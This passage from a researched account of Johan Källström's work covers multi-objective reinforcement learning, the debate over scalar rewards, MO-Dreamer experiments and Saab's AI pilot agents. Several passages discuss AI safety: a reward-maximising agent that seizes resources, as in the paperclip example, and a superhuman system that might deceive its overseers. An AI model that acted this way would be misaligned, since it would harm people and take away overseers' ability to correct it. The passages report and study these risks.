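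This order can save a lot of computation. The set of all Pareto optimal policies may be too large to find, but if the user's utility is a weighted sum, the software needs only the policies that score highest for some set of weights. Among the aggressive, cautious and balanced opponents described earlier, it needs two policies instead of three. Random mixtures of these can again serve users who care only about averages, but the guide warns against them where one bad outcome is unacceptable, as with a dam controller that might occasionally empty the reservoir.

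Developers must also ask whether the user cares about the average or about each occasion. If R is the vector of total rewards from one run, u the utility function and E the average over many runs, the two criteria are:

- Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[R])
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(R)]

SER suits a commuter whose employer lets an early day make up for a late one, while ESR suits one whose employer fines every late arrival. The two give the same result for weighted sums but can otherwise differ widely. If the lower score is what counts, choosing randomly between the aggressive and the cautious opponent is worth 5 under SER and 0 under ESR.

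Källström, Granlund and Heintz favoured ESR for air combat because a pilot wants to survive each mission and gains nothing from a good average over the campaign. They also doubted that a weighted sum could describe a pilot's priorities, since safety may outweigh everything else until the chance of survival is high enough. The adjustable agents of 2019 and 2020 all used weighted sums, so by that standard they only approximated those priorities. Hayes and colleagues noted that many learning methods fail under ESR and that researchers had neglected it, so better agents were not readily available.

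The guide also adds three situations to those in the survey by Roijers and colleagues: the agent asks about preferences while it learns, the preferences change over time, or the user reviews the results and adjusts them. In an example of the last, a city finds that its traffic controller keeps overall pollution low but lets it build up around a school. The city can then make air quality near schools a separate objective.

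### Is one number enough?

Some prominent researchers see no need for multi-objective methods. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and two DeepMind colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that tries only to avoid hunger must recognise nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals. They conjectured that a powerful learning agent in a rich enough environment could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad abilities like those of humans. They defined reward as a scalar, which in their view can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they regarded multi-objective learning as a specialised variant.

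Vamplew, Smith and colleagues disagreed in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). Källström is the third of the paper's twelve authors and Heintz is another, so its claims about AGI are a joint position and not evidence of Källström's own views on AI risk. His two first-author papers on pilot training, from 2020 and 2022, do not discuss the dangers of general AI.

Vamplew and colleagues argued that weighted sums can miss compromises such as the balanced opponent, and that no scalar can represent a strict ranking in which any gain in safety, however small, beats any gain in speed. They also argued that separate rewards help an agent adapt to change. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car that learned from one combined reward has to learn again, while one that kept fuel, time, comfort and safety separate can switch to a policy it has already learned. They answered the objection that vector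 rewards are the special case by replying that a scalar is a vector of length one.

Vamplew and colleagues also argued from biology. Evolution may select for reproduction alone, but animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and how much each matters depends on the animal's condition. Animals must respond to pain at once but can ignore hunger for hours. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Silver and colleagues could accept that all these drives evolved to serve a single goal. Vamplew and colleagues conceded that an agent with a scalar reward might develop internal objectives in the same way, but they thought it more practical to build them in.

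Vamplew and colleagues began their safety argument with an example from Silver and colleagues, in which an agent earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to use tools, found a company and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues used the example to illustrate how much intelligence a simple reward can produce. Vamplew and colleagues compared it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They concluded that even if scalar reward could produce general intelligence, it would bring unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

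They proposed that such systems learn policies for many possible priorities, that a responsible person select one, and that the systems be reviewed regularly. They also proposed that a system facing an unfamiliar trade-off hand the decision to a human or shut down safely. For example, an automated factory's controller may never have had to weigh an animal's life against production until a parrot gets loose in the factory.

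Separate objectives make such a review easier, but they do not remove the original danger. A pebble collector with a second objective for human safety can still ruin whatever its designers forgot to list. A scalar reward can also include a penalty for harming people, but a vector reward lets an overseer see the trade-off and change it. Vamplew and colleagues admitted that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they could not follow, and that their approach would not guarantee control.

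Three of the twelve authors, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, published an online post without Källström in January 2022, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. They expected multi-objective learning to need more computation, and more still as objectives are added, and noted that its algorithms were less mature. They explained that their agent also converts the vector of rewards into a single number, but does so internally after receiving the separate rewards, which an ordinary agent never receives. Much of the dispute is therefore about where this conversion happens and who can change it.

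### The case for scalar reward

The strongest defence of the scalar comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, although they did not write it as a reply to Vamplew and colleagues. They examined an older claim by Richard Sutton, one of the authors of *Reward is enough*, that maximising a sum of scalar rewards can express any goal. They proved that this holds exactly when a person's preferences between possible outcomes obey five rules:

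- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same first step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

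None of the listed rules concerns the number of objectives, so a taxi company that cares about safety, punctuality and energy can express its goal as a scalar if its trade-offs are consistent. If only the last rule fails, a scalar reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. This reward is the change in utility from each step, which Malerba and Mannion also used in their item-gathering grid.

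Under ESR, a person assigns a utility to the outcome of each mission and maximises average utility, and such preferences obey the first four rules. A scalar reward with enough memory can therefore express the criterion that Källström and his co-authors preferred for air combat. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accepted this when they wrote that an agent with a ready-made scalar reward can pursue ESR but not SER.

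A minimum probability of survival is different because it describes many missions rather than the outcome of one. Suppose a commander wants the highest mission score among plans with at least a 90% chance of survival. Plan A has a 90% chance and scores 5, while plan B has an 80% chance and scores 10, so the commander chooses A. Now let a coin toss decide whether to fly the plan or stay at home, which guarantees survival and scores 0. Plan A then has a 95% chance of survival and an average score of 2.5, while plan B has a 90% chance and an average score of 5. Both meet the limit, so the commander chooses B. Adding the same coin toss to both plans has reversed the choice, which breaks the independence rule, so no scalar reward can express this preference.

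Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that goals with such limits do not always meet their definition of a goal. A defender of vector rewards can answer that people often set such limits and want machines to respect them. Strictly ranking safety above speed breaks the continuity rule, and the two sides disagree about it in the same way.

Bowling and colleagues also provide a method for constructing the scalar reward, but it requires a complete and consistent set of preferences. The more pressing difficulty for an instructor is not having such a set before meeting the trainee.

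## Doctorate, later work and present role, 2023 to 2026

An instructor's priorities can also change during a course, for example when a trainee has learned to beat one kind of opponent and needs another. In 2023 Källström and Heintz introduced MO-Dreamer (Multi-Objective Dreamer), an agent that keeps learning while the preference weights change. Like the adjustable agent of 2019, it receives the weights as input. It also learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model, so it needs less experience of the environment itself.

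In *Model-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Utility Functions*, Källström and Heintz (2023) illustrate the problem with a mining company. When the price of ore or fuel changes, the company has to run its machines differently to make the most money, but the machines still move as before and the mines hold the same ore. A model of how the environment works therefore remains useful after the weights change, even though the best policy changes.

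### How MO-Dreamer learns

Källström and Heintz started from DreamerV2, an agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues had published in 2020 and tested on Atari games. Its neural networks compress each image of the environment into a state. They use that state and a chosen action to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode will end. During training, the model estimates each state twice, with and without the new image, and learns to bring the two estimates closer. It can then predict several steps ahead without images. For MO-Dreamer, Källström and Heintz replaced the predicted scalar reward with a vector reward.

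The agent uses these predictions for short practice runs of 15 steps, each starting from a situation it has met before. An "actor" chooses the actions, and a critic estimates the total reward to expect for each objective. Both receive the preference weights w. The program compares the outcome V of a practice run with the critic's estimate v and combines the differences into one number:

A = (V − v) · w

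If A is positive, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. Suppose the critic predicted 4 points for ore and −3 for fuel, and the practice run gave 6 and −4. The differences are +2 and −1. With weights of 0.8 for ore and 0.2 for fuel, A is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, so the action becomes more likely. With the weights swapped, A is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the same action becomes less likely.

Some practice runs use the weights that applied when the agent first met the situation, which keeps it from forgetting what it learned under earlier priorities. Others use the current weights. During the first fifth of training, half of the practice uses random weights, so the agent also prepares for priorities no user has given it yet.

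The agent's memory has two parts. The main part keeps runs with varied results, such as some that yield a lot of ore and others that use little fuel. When it is full, the program picks the run that adds the least variety and moves it to the second part, which discards its oldest runs first. Abels and colleagues had also divided the memory in two, but they enforced variety only in the second part, so the rule took effect late. Källström and Heintz wanted the rule to apply from the start because MO-Dreamer trains most intensively early on.

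### Tests in two games

The researchers tested MO-Dreamer in two simple games that others in the field use. In Minecart, the agent drives a cart to mines, digs up two kinds of ore and sells them at its base, while trying to save fuel. In Deep Sea Treasure, it steers a submarine towards one of ten treasures. Deeper treasures are worth more, but the agent loses a point with every step.

They drew the preference weights at random, with every combination that adds up to 1 equally likely. The weights changed after every episode in one set of tests, and in the other only after 1,000 episodes in Minecart and 100 in Deep Sea Treasure. Each agent trained ten times in each setting, for 1 million steps in Minecart and 100,000 in Deep Sea Treasure.

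The two competing methods were versions of Abels and colleagues' network with adjustable weights, and neither learned a model. One used prioritised replay, a standard method that favours stored experiences from which the agent still has much to learn. The other used near on-policy replay, which favours experiences similar to the current situation and weights. The table gives the average regret per episode, so lower is better. The figures for the two games are on different scales.

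| Agent | Minecart, frequent changes | Minecart, rare changes | Deep Sea Treasure, frequent changes | Deep Sea Treasure, rare changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Dreamer | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.650 | 0.790 |
| Near on-policy replay | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.789 | 0.843 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.771 | 0.909 |
| MO-Dreamer without varied memory | 0.079 | 0.101 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| MO-Dreamer without random practice weights | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.917 | 1.169 |

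In Minecart, MO-Dreamer had about half the regret of the other agents, and the gap was much larger than the variation between runs. Nobody knows the best possible policy for this game, so the researchers measured regret against a handwritten strategy, or against the best learning agent where that did better. This makes the agents' absolute figures approximate but does not affect their ranking.

The evidence from Deep Sea Treasure is weaker. With frequent changes, MO-Dreamer's lead of 0.121 over the better rival was smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.14 for MO-Dreamer and 0.16 for the rival). The lead also came from MO-Dreamer's fast start. After the first 20,000 steps, its average regret was higher than that of prioritised replay, at 0.459 compared with 0.330. With rare changes, MO-Dreamer ranked between the two rivals after the first 20,000 steps.

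Part of the fast start may come from better exploration. Random moves seldom reach the deep treasures in Deep Sea Treasure, so MO-Dreamer began with Plan2Explore, a method that sends the agent to places where its model is still poor. A few of the ten runs went badly and lowered the average. Källström and Heintz suspected that the memory was too small to hold enough attempts that reached the deeper treasures. The program also trained on 50-step extracts, which could leave out the moment the submarine collected its treasure.

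Removing the varied memory made the agent worse in all four settings. In Minecart, some agents without it kept mining one ore whatever the weights were. They often recovered later, but by then they had accumulated much regret.

The random practice weights made little difference in Minecart when the real weights changed after every episode, because the memory already held many examples. When the real weights changed rarely, removing the practice weights raised regret from 0.061 to 0.092. Over the roughly 38,000 episodes of the evaluation, an agent without practice weights encountered only about 38 sets of weights. Rare changes are closer to a training course, where an instructor might change the priorities a few times rather than after every flight.

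In another Minecart test, MO-Dreamer received only the quarter of the image around its cart. Its regret rose slightly, to 0.072 with frequent changes and 0.070 with rare ones, but stayed well below that of competing methods that received the full image. However, a cropped image is a much milder problem than an opponent jamming the radar.

At first, the learned model often failed to represent what was in the cart, so the agent received rewards for bringing home ore that it could not detect. An agent that learns from such a model may settle on a bad policy, such as staying at the base to save fuel. This made MO-Dreamer's results in Minecart vary more between runs than those of the other methods.

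These comparisons count steps in the game but not the computing time for practice inside the model. Early in training, MO-Dreamer updated its networks eight times between periods of play, and the researchers later cut this to two, mainly to save time. Using more computing time to reduce the number of game steps is worthwhile if the real environment takes much more computing time to run than the model, as a detailed air combat simulator may. Källström and Heintz did not test MO-Dreamer in such a simulator.

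They also tested only linear utility functions, which are weighted sums. They chose a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which every treasure is the best choice for some set of weights, so the game had no equivalent of the balanced opponent, which is not the best choice under any weights. They planned to study whether a model learned under weighted sums could help with other utility functions. This might require new ways of exploring, since an agent that follows weighted sums may rarely visit the situations that matter under those functions.

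The experiments ran on Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University. Källström (2022) had obtained an allocation on it from December 2022 to June 2023 for the project *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Agent-Based Simulation*.

### The dissertation

MO-Dreamer became the last technical chapter of the dissertation that Källström defended on 8 December 2023. Frans Oliehoek, a researcher from the Netherlands, chaired the examining committee, according to Linköping University.

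*Reinforcement Learning for Improved Utility of Simulation-Based Training* has two parts. The first analyses the needs of pilot training and develops the concept of an adaptive training system. It contains the user study, the experiments on coordination between agents and the system design. The second part covers methods for learning with several objectives, with one chapter on agents with adjustable priorities and one on MO-Dreamer.

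Källström concluded from the coordination experiments that agents learn more efficiently when they make fewer, higher-level decisions, like the 2019 agents that only chose an opponent. This also makes an adversary's doctrine easier to model, because a designer can describe it in terms of these decisions. More tentatively, he expected curricula and related methods to help agents discover new tactics from rare, general rewards in complex scenarios, but he had not shown this.

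The adjustable agent in the second part is called T-Actor, short for Tunable Actor. It develops the idea of the 2019 agent, and its chapter has the same main title as the 2019 workshop paper. *Reinforcement Learning for Improved Utility of Simulation-Based Training* describes the policies T-Actor learns as Pareto optimal, but an agent that relies on weighted sums, as the 2019 agent did, can still miss some Pareto optimal policies.

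Källström tested T-Actor in gridworlds and in the air combat training simulator he used as a case study, and found that it reduced the number of training steps. The reduction depends on how many different opponents a course requires, as it did in the 2019 gridworlds.

T-Actor and MO-Dreamer suit different stages of a course. T-Actor does all its learning in advance, while MO-Dreamer continues to learn after the priorities change. This could help if the new priorities lie outside what the agent has practised, but the opponent's behaviour might also change between exercises in ways no one had checked.

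Källström thought the results could apply to other kinds of training. The evidence for this is indirect, because the case study covered only air combat and the other tests used simple games.

### Utility functions for a single objective

After the doctorate, Källström co-wrote a short paper with eleven others that applied the same approach to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) was presented in May 2024 in a conference track for new ideas. It proposed that even an agent with a single objective should have a separate utility function. The reward would record what happened, such as how much ore a company mined, while the utility function would express what the user wanted from it. The agent could then learn policies for many possible utility functions, and the user could choose among them after seeing what each one does.

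Their main example is a mining company that can either continue its normal operations or send most of its workers to explore a risky new site. If the exploration fails, the company breaks its contracts with customers. It then pays a penalty p and also suffers damage to its reputation, h, which nobody can estimate well. The utility of mining an amount R is

u = dR − c(p + h)

where d is the price per unit and c is 1 if the company breaks a contract and 0 if it does not. Suppose the price is 1, the penalty is 20 and normal operations always yield 100 units, enough to meet the contracts. Exploration yields 300 units half the time and 20 the other half, when the company breaks its contracts. The risky plan is then worth 160 − ½(20 + h) = 150 − h/2 on average. It beats the safe plan if the damage to the company's reputation is below 100. Managers who cannot put a figure on that damage may still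 be able to decide whether it is above or below 100, once they have both plans in front of them.

The discount factor γ can work in the same way. Engineers usually fix it before training, although it also expresses a preference. If a gold nugget worth 3 lies two steps away and one worth 10 lies twenty steps away, an agent with γ = 0.9 values them at 2.4 and 1.2 and chooses the smaller one. With γ = 0.99, the values are 2.9 and 8.2, and it chooses the larger one. Vamplew and colleagues suggested training one agent for many values of γ, so that the user can see how the choice affects the agent's behaviour. They suggested the same for the degree of risk a user accepts.

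Another application comes from AI safety. An agent that always wants more reward may cause harm in pursuit of it, particularly if the reward does not fully describe what people want. The paper therefore considers a utility function with a target ω:

u = −|ω − R|

With a target of 10, an agent that collects 10 items has a utility of 0, and one that collects 15 has a utility of −5. Unlike the agent in Silver and colleagues' example, an agent with such a target has no reason to gather pebbles without limit. It could still take drastic steps to make sure it reached 10, so the target does not make it safe in general.

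Separating reward from utility also complicates learning. As in problems with several objectives, an agent whose utility function is not linear may need to remember the rewards it has received. Extra rewards for progress can distort the result. If an agent with a target of 10 receives 3 extra points for progress, it may stop after collecting 7 items. Vamplew and colleagues suggested treating such extra rewards as a separate objective.

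The paper contains no experiments, but argues that learning many policies at once may take little more effort than learning one, because experience under one utility function also helps with the others. Källström's 2019 tests give some support for this, though performance was usually slightly worse.

In *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Rodriguez-Soto (2026) treats the 2024 paper as one of the standard accounts of utility-based learning and shows that two common assumptions can fail: that an optimal policy exists for every utility function, and that a utility function can express every preference.

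The first assumption fails, for example, when an agent may choose at random between an action worth 10 and an action worth 0, and the user's utility equals the average reward below 10 but drops to 0 at exactly 10. Choosing the better action 99% of the time gives a utility of 9.9, and choosing it 99.9% of the time gives 9.99. The agent can always improve a little, so there is no best policy. The second assumption fails when a user ranks safety strictly above speed, a case that had also divided the two sides in the debate over scalar reward. Anyone can number a finite list of policies from worst to best, so this difficulty arises only when the possible results form a continuous range, as they do when an agent may mix policies at random.

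Rodriguez-Soto gives conditions under which an optimal policy exists, with separate conditions for users who care about the average result (SER) and users who care about the result on each occasion (ESR). He also gives conditions under which a utility function can represent a user's preferences. Developers can use these conditions to check that a problem has a solution before they commit computing time to it.

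### Position since the doctorate

Källström's present role is uncertain because no dated first-hand page giving his current post has been found. His last documented affiliation is Linköping University, which appears beside his name on the May 2024 paper, but this may refer to where he did the research rather than to a current job. The publication list on his dblp page, *Johan Källström*, in the computer science bibliography ends with that paper, but dblp last updated this version on 5 May 2024, so it cannot show whether he published anything later.

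Saab has meanwhile taken up AI both for training pilots and for flying aircraft. In late August 2026 it presented Project Skynapse, a simulator system that tailors missions to each Gripen E pilot's weaknesses, the aviation news outlet AIN (2026) reported in September. A small group already uses it, and Saab expects that it could cut training after a software update from 6 to 12 months to a couple of days. The system resembles the adaptive one that Källström, Granlund and Heintz proposed in 2022, but this does not establish a connection. On 28 May 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, controlled a Gripen E in flight. It manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat against a manned Gripen D and cued the pilot to fire, according to Felstead's *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E* (2025). In November 2026 Saab revealed that it had also tested its own agents on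 the Gripen E for around two years, and its head of advanced programs, Peter Nilsson, called them ready for operational use. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) adds that Saab trains these agents with reinforcement learning and that a new computing centre in Linköping lets it simulate a one-hour flight a billion times in the time that 1,200 simulations used to take. None of these accounts mentions Källström.
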